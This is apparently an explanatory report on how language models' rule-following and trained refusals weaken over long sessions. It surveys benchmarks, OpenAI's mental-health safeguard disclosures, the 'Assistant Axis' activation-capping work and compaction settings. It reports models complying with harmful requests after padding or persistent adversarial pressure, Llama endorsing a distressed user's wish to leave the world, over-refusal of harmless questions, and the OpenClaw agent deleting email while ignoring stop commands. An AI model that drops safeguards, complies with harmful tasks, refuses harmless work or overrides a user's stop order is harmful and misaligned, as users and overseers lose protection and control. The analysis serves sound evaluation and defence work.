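One experiment could separate the two explanations, precedent and dilution. A tester would take a session at turn 25, rewrite the model's earlier replies so that all of them obey the rule, and send the probe. Compliance would recover if precedent was the cause and stay low if dilution was. Gamage proposes a similar experiment as future work. Operators could run the test themselves, because their software can edit the history before sending it. They could use the result to decide whether to correct a model's first violation in the history, which would help against precedent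 but do little against dilution.

### Fifty turns, with rules that change

Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026) extended the test to 50 turns in *SEQUOR* and varied when the rules were introduced. They took rules such as "Don't use any pronouns" and "Include rhymes" from real chatbot conversations, and kept only those that models usually break unless asked to follow them. Little of the compliance they measured is therefore behavior the models would have shown anyway. Each of 200 simulated users asks 50 questions about an ordinary day, and a reply passes if it satisfies every rule in force.

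The table shows how many percentage points the pass rate fell between turn 1 and turn 50. The first figure is the average of 11 models, and the second is for the best of them, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite.

| Regime | Rules | Average fall | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single | One, given at turn 1 | 26 | 10.5 |
| Tuples | Three, given at turn 1 | 38 | 24 |
| Replace | A new rule replaces the old one every ten turns | 23 | 11.5 |
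| Add | One, with a second at turn 11 and a third at turn 21 | 65 | 40 |
| Everything | Random additions and replacements | 27 | 9 |

The 65-point fall in the Add regime exaggerates the effect of length, because the model has one rule to follow at turn 1 and three at turn 50. Three rules are harder to satisfy than one, even if they don't interact. If a model follows each of three independent rules 95 percent of the time, it satisfies all three in 86 percent of replies. If each rate drops ten points to 85 percent, the joint rate drops to 61 percent. But operators do add rules mid-session, so the Add figure may be the most realistic of the five.

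The most informative result comes from the Replace regime, where models followed a new rule at turn 41 about as well as they had followed the first rule at turn 1. The forty turns before the new rule had not reduced compliance, but the turns after it did. Compliance also declined faster after a replacement. At turn 50, only nine turns after the last new rule, the pass rate was 23 points below its level at turn 1, nearly as large a loss as the Single regime showed over 49 turns. Precedent could explain this, since the history by then is full of replies that follow older rules, but Canaverde and colleagues did not test this explanation.

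These losses appeared long before the windows were full. A conversation in the Single regime averaged 41,000 tokens, and for Gemini 34,000, about 3 percent of its window. (A few conversations did outgrow a smaller model's window. The software then cut the oldest messages, so some rules may have disappeared entirely.)

The judge, gpt-oss-120b, saw only the rule and one reply, so a long history could not mislead it. On test replies already known to comply or not, it accepted 88 percent of the compliant ones and rejected 99 percent of the others. If it was equally accurate on early and late replies, its errors could not have created a decline, but they would have made the measured decline about an eighth smaller than the true one.

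### Models that hold their rules

Zhu and Yuan found almost no decline over a shorter span. The seven models they tested, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, satisfied both the request and the rule in 90.9 percent of tests at turn 3 and 90.0 percent at turn 12. In a longer test, they dropped Gemini 3.1 Pro, the weakest model, and kept only rules about numbers, format and logic. Compliance was 94 percent at turn 12, 96 percent at turn 30 and 90 percent at turn 50. Each figure comes from 72 replies, so the fall between turn 12 and turn 50 is a difference of three replies.

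The models were worst at following rules that contained a number. At turn 50 they could state such a rule every time but followed it in only 19 of 24 replies. In all five failures they miscounted something, such as words. These failures look more like mistakes in carrying out the rule than signs that the rule had stopped influencing the models.

The choice of models probably explains part of the difference from SEQUOR, where ten of the 11 models had parameters that anyone can download, and some were small. But an operator can't use a model's size or general reputation to predict how it will drift. In the Single regime, gpt-oss-120b lost 35.5 points, while the smaller GLM-4.7-Flash lost 4.5.

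Ma and Liu (2025), in *Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models*, ran longer conversations, of up to 200 turns. They gave each model 12 facts or instructions at the start, then added 400 to 800 words of irrelevant text at every turn. OpenAI's GPT-4o still had all 12 right when its test stopped at turn 142, and a DeepSeek model had all 12 right at turn 200. This is good evidence that models can retain early information over a long session, but the models kept repeating the facts in their own summaries, so there was nearly always a recent copy in the conversation. In normal use, a rule such as "don't delete anything yet" isn't repeated this way.

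What users say can matter more than how many turns they take. Kruthof compared six-turn conversations in which the user only wrote "Continue" with others in which the user asked for more novelty or one more component. These requests lowered adherence by a further third of a point on the 0 to 4 scale. A test that uses polite, neutral filler may therefore miss drift in a product whose users argue with it.

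In *IHBench* (2026), the task success of voice agents declined gradually with the number of user messages in 24 of 26 configurations. The average slope was −0.03 per turn in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of successes to failures. At that rate, a system that starts at 80 percent would fall to about 69 percent after 20 turns. By the same calculation, models with downloadable parameters would fall to 58 percent and closed models to 74 percent. These figures measure task success, which can fall because later requests are harder, so they are weaker evidence about whether systems keep following rules.

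### Long inputs and context rot

Longer inputs affect more than rule-following. For its technical report *Context Rot* (2025), the database company Chroma tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5. Their performance became less reliable as the input grew, even on simple tasks.

One cause is that models find information partly by matching words. Kutomanov describes a test called NoLiMa, in which the question shares no words with the passage that answers it. At 32,000 tokens, 11 of 13 models scored less than half as well as they had on short inputs. GPT-4o did better, but its score still fell from 99 percent to 70 percent. Standing rules are often hard to find for the same reason, since a message like "continue" shares no words with "don't delete anything until I confirm".

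Models can also fail after finding the relevant text. Ma and Liu cite work by Du and colleagues in which models could repeat all the evidence they needed but still lost between 14 and 85 percent of their accuracy as irrelevant text lengthened the input. Similarly, in Zhu and Yuan's tests, models stated a rule and broke it anyway.

The position of a rule in the text also affects compliance. In a 2024 test called MMMT-IF, which Kutomanov also describes, users gave formatting rules at different points in a conversation about images. Compliance fell from 81 percent at the first turn to 64 percent at the twentieth. Repeating all the rules at the end of the input raised compliance by 22 points on average, which means much of the loss came from rules that were still in the text but far back or scattered.

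None of these tests of rule-following comes near a million tokens. Gamage's longest sessions had about 35,000, and Kruthof's longest filled 6.3 percent of the model's window. An operator who applies the results to a session of 900,000 tokens is extrapolating more than twentyfold, and to newer models than most of those tested. The decline could be much worse at that length, or better training could have removed most of it. *DIAL* offers one reason for optimism, because training on earlier conversation turns reduced the drift that remained after its training on short texts.

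### Drift as a process that settles

Dongre and colleagues dispute the idea that drift keeps accumulating. They measure it without any rule, as the distance between the tested model and a reference model, GPT-4.1, that reads the same conversation and the original goal. If q<sub>t</sub>(y) is the probability that the tested model gives to a possible next token y at turn t, and p<sub>t</sub>(y) the probability from the reference, the distance is

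D<sub>t</sub> = Σ<sub>y</sub> q<sub>t</sub>(y) × ln(q<sub>t</sub>(y) ÷ p<sub>t</sub>(y))

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero when the two are identical. If there are only two possible tokens, and the reference gives them 90 and 10 percent while the tested model gives them 50 percent each, the divergence is about 0.51.

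In the first experiment, three open-weight models rewrote a passage over eight turns. They had to keep a formal tone, use exactly three bullet points and stay within a word limit, while the user increasingly asked for anecdotes and a chattier style. In the second, models were given a fixed goal and played customers of a shop or an airline. In both experiments, the divergence rose and fell from turn to turn rather than climbing steadily.

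To explain this, they propose that each turn's change depends on the current level, and fit a straight line:

D<sub>t+1</sub> − D<sub>t</sub> = a + b × D<sub>t</sub> + noise

When b is negative, high values tend to fall back, and the average change is zero at −a/b. For Llama 3.1 8B, they estimate a = 29.2 and b = −1.43, so the value should settle at about 20.4.

The flat trend is a real finding, but the line fit adds less than it seems to. If the divergence varied randomly around a fixed average, with no force pulling it back, a lower value would still usually follow a high one, and the fit would give b = −1. The estimates for GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.1 70B are −0.96 and −1.05, as pure noise would produce. With reminders, the estimate for Llama 3.1 8B is −2.44. Taken literally, that would make each deviation 1.44 times as large as the one before, in the opposite direction, so the process would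 never settle. Eight turns give only seven changes to fit, too few to tell these possibilities apart.

The measure also does not detect drift that both models share. If a long history pushed the tested model and GPT-4.1 toward the same violation, the divergence would stay low even as compliance fell.

Their reminders helped modestly. Restating the customer's goal at turns 4 and 7 reduced the average divergence by 6 to 12 percent, and a judge's score for staying on goal rose from about 2.8 to 3.4 out of 5. In the rewriting task, the estimated level fell from 20.4 to 17.6 for Llama 3.1 8B but rose from 14.8 to 15.7 for the 70B model. Kruthof's results also vary by model. Having models review the requirements partway through reduced the share of failing proposals from 55 to 36 percent for Qwen3-235B, but only from 93 to 92 percent for Llama 3.3 70B.

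A plateau appears in some compliance data. In Kruthof's pressured conversations, the share of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's proposals that stretched or broke a requirement jumped from 42 percent at turn 1 to 79 percent at turn 2, then rose slowly to 87 percent by turn 5. GPT-5.4's share never exceeded 21 percent. Flash-Lite's compliance roughly leveled off after turn 2, but at a very poor level, and its proposals kept growing more complicated throughout.

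Steady decline fits the results for SEQUOR's single rule and Mistral's bullet points better, since compliance was still falling at turn 50 and turn 25, respectively. The two patterns may even describe the same process at different speeds. Suppose compliance starts at 95 percent and eventually settles at 60, with the remaining gap shrinking by 5 percent each turn. Compliance would be 83 percent after eight turns and 63 percent after 50. Someone who stopped at turn 8 would have seen only a third of the eventual loss, and with few sessions might have mistaken it for noise.

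### How many sessions a test needs

Suppose an operator runs 27 long sessions and sees no violation. If the true violation rate is p, the chance of that result is (1 − p)<sup>27</sup>. The highest rate that still gives it a 5 percent chance is

p = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/27</sup> = 10.5 percent

A common shortcut, three divided by the number of sessions, gives 11 percent. A clean record over 27 sessions is therefore compatible with an assistant that breaks the rule about one time in nine. To rule out higher rates with the same confidence, the operator needs this many sessions without a single violation:

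| Violation rate to rule out | Clean sessions needed |
|---|---|
| 10 percent | 29 |
| 5 percent | 59 |
| 2 percent | 149 |
| 1 percent | 299 |
| 0.1 percent | 2,995 |

Comparing two depths takes more sessions, because both rates are uncertain. Let p₁ be the compliance rate in fresh sessions and p₂ the rate at the tested length. For the usual standard, an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference and a 5 percent risk of a false alarm, the number of sessions at each depth is roughly

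n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

For a fall from 95 to 85 percent, the bracket is 0.175 and the squared difference is 0.01, which gives 138 trials at each depth. A slightly different version of the formula gives 141, so about 140 is a fair target. With 30 trials at each depth, as in Gamage's experiment, a rate of 95 percent has to fall to about 69 percent before the test will reliably detect the change. Thirty trials are enough to detect the change in Mistral's bullet points, but too few to reliably detect most drift that an operator would care about.

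Gamage also estimates a "safe turn depth", the point at which compliance drops below half. For Mistral it is 10.6 turns, with an uncertainty range of 5 to 17. Half is also too low a threshold to call safe when the rule protects someone's email.

These calculations assume independent sessions, and 50 replies from one session are not 50 independent tests. If the model starts using bullet points at turn 12, it will probably use them at turn 13. Kutomanov cites a calculation by Miller in which related questions made the true margin of error up to three times the simple formula's result. Offsetting a threefold increase takes nine times as many tests. Repeating one script has a similar weakness. In Gamage's arm without extra tools, the messages and tool results were the same in every trial, and the sampling temperature was zero, which removes most of the randomness from replies. The 30 trials are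 therefore close to repeats of a single conversation and show little about how well the rule would hold in a different one. An operator should vary the emails, the employee's wording and the order of events.

Probing copies of the same session at several depths can reduce the number of sessions needed, because each session serves as its own comparison. If every session that breaks the rule early also breaks it late, about 76 sessions can detect the fall from 95 to 85 percent. If early and late results are unrelated, the number goes back to about 140. At Claude Opus 5.5's prices, with caching, 140 sessions of 900,000 tokens cost about $1,800 in input, and each extra probe on a copy adds at most about 20 cents while the cache lasts.

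## Testing whether refusals and safeguards hold

Operators also rely on behavior that the developer trained into the model. If an employee asks the mailbox assistant to draft a fake invoice, the model should refuse even though the firm never wrote a rule about fraud. That refusal can fail late in a session because the model has to recognize the request as fraud, and by then the request is one short message after several hundred emails.

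### Harmful tasks in a long context

In December 2025, Hadeliya and colleagues published probably the most direct test of how context length affects trained refusals. They used AgentHarm, a benchmark in which an agent with simulated tools, such as a search engine and a social media account, is told to carry out harmful tasks that take several steps. It has 44 tasks in eight categories, including fraud and disinformation, and each task comes in four versions. They chose the easiest version, which spells out the steps and names the first tool, so that failures would result from length rather than difficulty.

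They then added between 1,000 and 200,000 tokens of padding, of four types:

- random tokens
- passages of fiction
- encyclopedia articles and textbook passages on topics related to the task
- descriptions of other tasks, which the model was told to ignore

The padding went either before the task, like a window full of past work, or after it, as if a user had kept adding material. A harm score between 0 and 1 gave credit for completed steps, and a judge model decided which runs counted as refusals. These are the results with random padding after the task:

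| Model | Refusal of harmful tasks | Score on harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | From about 5% to nearly 40% at 200,000 tokens | From 80% to 40% |
| Grok 4 Fast | From about 80% to 10% or 40% at 200,000 tokens | Down to zero |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Fairly steady, then a jump near the end of its window | Down 10 points |
| GPT-5 | Very high up to 150,000 tokens | Not tested above 10,000 tokens |

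The paper is inconsistent about how often Grok refused with 200,000 tokens of padding. The abstract gives a refusal rate of about 10 percent, but the results section describes it as "half as high" as the original 80 percent, which would be about 40 percent. At 10 percent, Grok would have stopped refusing seven in eight of the tasks it once refused, and at 40 percent, only half of them. The more cautious reading is a fall of about 40 percentage points.

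The changes weren't steady either. GPT-4.1-nano refused less often at 800,000 tokens than at 200,000, although its work had become even worse. It also completed the largest amount of harmful work when the padding was fiction and the smallest when the padding described other tasks. Grok's scores showed no such pattern.

### What a refusal rate leaves out

It is tempting to conclude that length made GPT-4.1-nano safer and Grok more dangerous. But with 200,000 tokens of padding, GPT-4.1-nano's harm score fell to about a third of its original level, and refusals explain only part of that. If a model refuses a share R of harmful tasks and completes a share k of the work in the rest, its harm score is

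H = (1 − R) × k

The rise in refusals lowers 1 − R from 0.95 to 0.60, which alone would cut H by 37 percent. The model's score on harmless tasks halved. If k also halved, the two effects together would leave 0.63 × 0.5, or 32 percent, of the original H, which is close to the measured result. This rough estimate suggests that GPT-4.1-nano's loss of capability reduced harm at least as much as its increased refusals did.

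Grok's harm score also fell, even though it refused less. By 200,000 tokens it could no longer finish harmless tasks, so it presumably attempted harmful tasks more often and failed at those too. The lower score is little reassurance about later models, because a model that stopped refusing but remained capable would complete the harmful tasks.

Some refusals may have nothing to do with safety, as Hadeliya and colleagues suspected. *Prompt Design at Scale* supports this suspicion. In that experiment, models were asked questions about a long fictional reference work, and some questions contained a false statement that the model should have corrected. Claude Haiku 4.5 declined none of these questions at 2,000 tokens and 90 percent at 128,000. Claude Sonnet 5 went from 15 percent at 2,000 tokens to 79 percent at 512,000, and Gemini 3.5 Flash from almost none to 35 percent at 256,000. A judge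 that counted every non-answer as a refusal would record all three models as becoming more careful, even though none of the questions was dangerous.

A better measure compares harmful and harmless requests at the same length:

G(L) = R<sub>harmful</sub>(L) − R<sub>harmless</sub>(L)

Suppose a model refuses 90 percent of harmful requests and 2 percent of harmless ones in a fresh session, but 95 percent and 60 percent at 300,000 tokens. The usual measure, the refusal rate for harmful requests, has risen by five points. But the gap between the two rates has shrunk from 88 points to 35, so the model is now much worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

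The model used as judge can also distort the comparison. GPT-4.1-nano judged the refusals of three of the four models, including its own. It missed many of GPT-5's refusals because GPT-5 tends to offer a harmless alternative instead of saying no. The researchers therefore judged GPT-5 using GPT-4o with a stricter prompt. For these reasons, comparing one model across context lengths is safer than comparing two models.

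An agent can also refuse too late. It might look up a supplier's bank details and draft a fake invoice before declining to send it. Hadeliya and colleagues found that only a small share of refusals came after the agent had begun using tools, but this share grew as the context got longer, especially for Grok. Operators therefore need to log what an agent did before refusing as well as the refusal itself.

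*BLINDSPOT* (2026), a benchmark from Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute and IBM Research, comes closer to what an operator needs. It classifies each session as safe completion, correct refusal, unsafe completion, over-refusal or indeterminate, so a model can't look safe by declining everything. It covers 13 models and more than 2,500 sessions, averaging 14.7 turns each. Some failures appeared only after several safe steps, so a test that stopped at the first response would have missed them.

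### Later tests of refusals

There seems to be no published rerun of the padding experiment on the leading models of 2026, and the original did not include the Claude family. *Constitutional adapters* (2026) describes a similar test, in which researchers padded prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards. They compared a protective system prompt with defenses that changed the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text, at every token. The system prompt was competitive at short lengths, but as the padding grew, it did worse than no protective prompt at all. The best of the activation-based defenses remained effective. This fits the dilution account, since a system prompt at one end of the history gets further away as the history grows, while a change made at every token does not.

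*MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) tests models that take both images and text, using only requests that a model had refused without tools. Models refused less often in runs with more tool calls. That correlation is weak evidence, because a model that refuses at once makes no further calls, so the long runs are bound to include many in which it had already gone along with the request. A second experiment is more convincing. When the researchers repeated the original request and image before the model's final decision, it refused more often. The tool results had probably distracted the model from the request, although repeating a request also gives the model a second chance to judge it.

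Users who keep asking create a different sort of long session. Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, had a second copy of each model play a user who pursued one harmful request to the end. A separate classifier judged every reply. The table gives the percentage of replies it judged safe:

| Model | Request | First reply | Sixth reply | 51st reply |
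|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | Medical | 90 | 46 | 28 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Weapons | 100 | 55 | 38 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Medical | 100 | 43 | 22 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Weapons | 100 | 61 | 44 |
| Gemma-4-26B | Medical | 85 | 38 | 15 |
| Gemma-4-26B | Weapons | 100 | 52 | 36 |

In every row, between two thirds and three quarters of the fall had happened by the sixth reply, so capping sessions at 50 turns would prevent very little of it.

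The simulated user's messages generally became more innocuous as the conversation went on, but the model's replies kept getting worse, so the last message alone can't explain the decline. The history also contained earlier concessions, which could have served as precedents in the same way as a first forbidden bullet point. Salmani and Lewis don't attribute the decline to length, because repetition, old replies and turn count all increased together. They tested only two requests, on fairly small models, with a single classifier as judge.

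### People in distress

For a chatbot open to the public, the most serious failures may involve someone in crisis who has no wish to get around the safeguards. In OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), published in August of that year, the company acknowledged that its safeguards work better in short exchanges. As a conversation grows, it wrote, "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when a person first mentions intent, and then, after many messages, give an answer that goes against its safeguards. (Some such conversations have led to lawsuits.)

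More precisely, the training's effect on the replies weakens. OpenAI's statement matters because the company sees how its own product behaves, but it gave no failure rate and did not say at what length the problem starts.

A week later, OpenAI said in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) that it would soon send conversations that show signs of acute distress to a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers, even if the user had picked a different model. This is a sensible precaution, since in OpenAI's tests, reasoning models applied safety guidelines more consistently. It also complicates any test of drift in ChatGPT, because the model may change between turn 1 and turn 100.

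OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) reports 65 to 80 percent fewer responses that fell short of the behavior the company wanted. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* gives some of the underlying levels, including a rise in compliance from 77 to 91 percent in suicide-related tests. That rise can be described as an 18 percent improvement in safe responses or a 61 percent cut in failures, so a percentage change means little without the level it started from. For longer conversations, heise online's *ChatGPT* reports an expected reliability of 95 percent.

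### The May 2026 figures

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports further progress but omits the levels. In long conversations, safe responses improved by 50 percent in suicide and self-harm cases and by 16 percent in cases of possible harm to others. The natural reading is that the share of safe responses became 1.5 times as large as before, which is compatible with very different products:

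| Safe before | Safe after | Reduction in failures |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 30% | 13% |
| 40% | 60% | 33% |
| 60% | 90% | 75% |

Since the new share can't exceed 100 percent, the figure means the old one was at most 67 percent, so at least a third of the earlier responses in the self-harm test were not the intended safe ones. By the same reasoning, at least 14 percent failed in the harm-to-others test. These results are hard to reconcile with the 95 percent from October unless the tests were different, which they probably were. OpenAI designed the May evaluations around challenging cases. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 system card* describes the October tests in similar terms and warns that their error rates don't represent average traffic.

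OpenAI also doesn't state how many conversations it tested, how long they were, or the margin of error. Above all, it reports no comparable result for short conversations. If safe responses improved by 50 percent in those too, the model got better in general, and long conversations remained as much of a weak spot as before.

The same announcement introduced safety summaries, which are short factual notes about earlier signs of danger that ChatGPT can use in a later conversation. A model trained for safety reasoning writes them, and OpenAI keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when a serious concern arises. The notes bring in facts from another chat that would trigger a trained response, whereas ordinary compaction can remove such facts. In tests of GPT-5.5 Instant across several conversations, safe responses improved by 52 percent in harm-to-others cases and 39 percent in suicide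 and self-harm cases, but the announcement again gives no baseline.

In more than 4,000 evaluations, the notes averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The lower accuracy score matters because an error could mark someone as dangerous based on something they never wrote, or leave out the sentence that mattered. OpenAI found that the notes made no meaningful difference to which responses users preferred in everyday chats. This finding is a useful check on over-caution, but it doesn't measure the rate of false alarms.

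### Outside tests with simulated patients

Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, tested nine chatbots from five companies with 30 simulated users, one for each combination of five psychological vulnerabilities, such as depression and mania, and six aims, such as seeking reassurance or becoming dependent on the chatbot. Each user talked to each chatbot three times, for a total of 810 conversations. A judge model scored every turn from 1 to 10 for concerning behavior. These judgments are hard, as the modest correlations show: 0.49 between the judge model and individual clinicians, and 0.41 between the clinicians themselves.

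Concerning behavior increased from turn to turn, and fastest with simulated users in mania or psychosis. Part of this trend may come from the design, because the simulated user tried to provoke a failure and the conversation stopped once it succeeded, so bad replies tended to come last. The trend also covers at most ten turns. Scores differed widely between chatbots. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, averaging 1.02, close to the lowest possible score, and GPT-5 was next at 3.02. Newer versions generally did better than older ones, except in the Grok family.

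Other evidence is mixed. In *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (2025), the odds that the open model OLMo-2-32b acknowledged a risk rose by 62 percent roughly every two turns. When a prompt about past suicidal thoughts came on the first turn, the model acknowledged the risk only 27 percent of the time. At that rate of increase, the figure would be about 49 percent four turns later. The simulated users disclosed more risk factors as the conversation continued, so a longer history contained more evidence as well as more text. Kalinich, Luccarelli and colleagues (2026), in *Conversational trajectory degrades large language model detection of suicidal ideation*, report the opposite from a preregistered comparison with clinicians.

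All these tests score what the chatbot writes, so they can't detect whether the person using it is deteriorating, however many turns they run. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (2026), a viewpoint article, argues that this can happen even if no single reply is unsafe, for instance when a person loses sleep or withdraws from other people.

### The Assistant Axis

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked inside models for a sign of what goes wrong in such conversations. They propose that training teaches a model to play one character, a helpful assistant, of the many it could play, and that some conversations pull it out of character. They studied Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, whose activations anyone can inspect.

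To find the direction in the activations that corresponds to being the assistant, they did the following:

1. They had the model play 275 roles, from "consultant" to "ghost", and answer 240 questions in each, with five differently worded system prompts per role.
2. A judge model discarded the answers in which it hadn't really taken on the role.
3. They averaged the activations over the remaining answers, which gave one long list of numbers, or vector, per role.
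4. They did the same for answers the model gave as its normal self.
5. They subtracted the average of the role vectors from the normal one.

In symbols, the axis is

v = a<sub>assistant</sub> − average of a<sub>role</sub>

where each a is an average activation. A model whose activations lie far along v is behaving like its usual self. As a check, they also compared the role vectors without telling the analysis which was the assistant. The main way in which the roles differed turned out to be nearly the same direction, with sober roles such as "reviewer" at one end and "bard" and "ghost" at the other.

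Shifting the models' activations along this direction changed their behavior. When the researchers pushed activations toward the assistant end, the models gave fewer harmful answers to prompts that cast them as a harmful character. When they pushed the other way, the models more readily claimed to be someone else, sometimes with an invented name and birthplace.

Lu and colleagues then had three other models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four subjects. Coding and writing help kept the models near the assistant end. Therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI moved them well away from it, even though the users weren't trying to break the safeguards. In one example, Llama went from replying cautiously to endorsing a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind.

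Distance from the assistant end is a warning sign but doesn't prove harm. In a separate test, Qwen first answered an unrelated question in some role and then received a harmful request. The further the first answer was from the assistant end, the more often the model complied, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. But the "angel" and "demon" roles were about equally far from that end, and the demon was more dangerous.

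### Activation capping and its costs

The proposed remedy, activation capping, stops the activations from moving too far from the assistant end. Despite the name, it works as a floor. For an activation h and a threshold τ, the software replaces h as follows:

h ← h − v × min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

⟨h, v⟩ measures how far h lies along the axis, with v scaled to length one. Suppose τ is 5. If ⟨h, v⟩ is 8, the minimum is zero and nothing changes. If it is 3, the minimum is −2, so the software adds 2v to h, which raises ⟨h, v⟩ to 5. The parts of h unrelated to the axis don't change.

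Lu and colleagues set τ at the 25th percentile of their recorded values, roughly where normal assistant answers lie. They applied it in eight of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. On prompts asking the model to play a harmful character, harmful responses fell by nearly 60 percent. Scores for instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence didn't fall overall, and a few rose slightly.

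Capping seems to barely reduce performance, but the researchers tried many settings and picked the best on these same tests. The four benchmarks also don't cover fiction or role-play, where users want the model to leave its usual character. Capping would probably hurt a storytelling product more than a bank's. Without capping, the harmful prompts worked between 65 and 88 percent of the time across the three models, so a 60 percent cut would still leave roughly a quarter to a third of them working.

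There is much less evidence about long conversations, only a few case studies in which the researchers replayed the same user messages with capping on. The capped models encouraged users to seek other people's help and stopped reinforcing their delusions. But a real user would have responded differently to these new replies, so the replays can't show how the conversations would have continued.

The method requires access to a model's activations, so someone who runs an open model on their own servers could use it, but an operator who rents a model through a developer's interface can't. The three models tested are also some way behind the current leading models, and none was run as a reasoning model.

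### Length or subject matter

In the Assistant Axis conversations, subject matter explains the drift better than length does. A 15-turn conversation about grief moved the models far, while one of the same length about code did not. Lu and colleagues also found that the meaning of the latest user message explained between 53 and 77 percent of the variation in a model's position on the axis, but only about 10 percent of the change since the model's previous reply. The position therefore seems to depend more on what the user has just written than on a gradual buildup over the conversation.

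Models can also come back. In one case, Qwen was playing a broker of inside information, and a run of ordinary how-to questions returned it to the normal range. It then refused the next harmful request in half of the repeated trials, after consistently going along with the earlier ones. The history still counted for something, or it would presumably have refused more often. (And the latest message isn't independent of the history, since a user who writes something desperate at turn 12 is often responding to turn 11.)

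Results from Weilnhammer and colleagues' control group are consistent with this. Simulated users with no psychological vulnerability pursued the same six aims but drew significantly less concerning behavior from the chatbots.

Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ContextEcho*, separated the effects of content and length more directly. They compared histories from real programming sessions with meaningless filler of the same length and turn structure. After each, they asked the model personal questions, such as its favorite programming language, and a judge scored from 0 to 3 how much the answer sounded like the usual assistant. In one long session, 17 of 23 models shifted by at least 0.3 points relative to filler. Across 57 sessions, the shift appeared by the first checkpoint and shrank slightly afterward. Compaction changed the gap by only 0.03 points on average.

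This is good evidence against slow accumulation, but it concerns harmless changes in manner, such as admitting to liking Python, more than safeguards. The size of the effect also depended on which model judged it, and five judge models disagreed even about its direction in the full set of sessions. Ding and colleagues found the shift in programming sessions, where Lu and colleagues had found little, perhaps because hours of real agent work differ from a short simulated chat, or because the two teams measured different things.

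People have also used very long inputs deliberately to weaken models' safeguards, but the content of those inputs matters. According to *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?* (2026), adding harmless exchanges to the history made Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-31B less likely to comply with a harmful request. It had no significant effect on OLMo-3.1-32B and made GPT-OSS-20B slightly more likely to comply. If length alone weakened refusals, all four models should have become more likely to comply.

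Length must have some effect, though, because Hadeliya and colleagues changed refusal rates by adding random tokens, which had no subject. Most of those changes appeared beyond 50,000 tokens, and the conversations about distress were far shorter. Nobody appears to have tested length and distress together, as in the case OpenAI described in 2025 of a person in crisis many messages into a conversation.

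The missing experiment would be fairly simple. Testers would write one conversation with a distressed user and one with an ordinary user, then prepare each at 5,000 tokens and at 300,000, using everyday material as padding. All four versions would end with the same worrying message. If replies got worse only in the distressed conversations, regardless of length, a limit on session length would protect nobody, because replies could be just as bad in a new session. If replies were worst in the long distressed conversation, a limit would help the users most at risk.

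## Choosing when to summarize the history

In February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, lost control of an AI agent that was deleting her email. The agent was OpenClaw, an open-source assistant she ran on a Mac mini. According to her posts, which Willison (2026) reproduces, she had asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and added "don't action until I tell you to". A screenshot shows the agent preparing to trash everything older than February 15 that wasn't on its list of emails to keep. Yue told it three times from her phone to stop, but it carried on until she ran to the computer and shut it down.

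Yue blamed compaction. She wrote that the same routine had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, which "lost my original instruction". AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) also attributes this explanation to her. She wasn't certain of the whole story. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes a later reply in which she says she had removed every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find, but may have missed one.

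Compaction can't easily explain why the agent ignored the stop commands, since those were the newest messages in the conversation. The software may have delivered them late. Accounts of the damage also differ. Windows Central reports hundreds of deleted emails, while *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the agent deleted the entire inbox. But if Yue is right about the trigger, her weeks of testing could not have revealed the problem, because the test inbox was too small to cause a compaction.

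### The four steps of compaction

Anthropic's *Context editing* describes how compaction works in the company's toolkit for developers:

1. **Trigger.** After each reply, the software adds up the tokens in the history and compares the total with the threshold.
2. **Summarizing prompt.** Once the total passes the threshold, the software adds a message that asks the model to summarize the work so far.
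3. **Replacement.** The software deletes the entire history and puts the summary in its place.
4. **Continuation.** The model carries on from the summary as if it were the original conversation.

In Anthropic's example, a history of nearly 100,000 tokens shrinks to 2,000 or 3,000.

Default thresholds for summarizing the history vary widely. Anthropic's toolkit compacts at 100,000 tokens. AWS's *Compaction* gives a default of 150,000 for Claude on Amazon's cloud, with a minimum of 50,000. Inspect, the testing software of Britain's AI Security Institute, compacts at 90 percent of the window (UK AISI, *Compaction*). Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, put the usual figure for agent software at 90 to 95 percent. With a million-token window, 90 percent is 900,000 tokens, six times Amazon's default. An operator who never checked this setting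 could therefore have the history summarized at 100,000 tokens or at 900,000, depending on the software.

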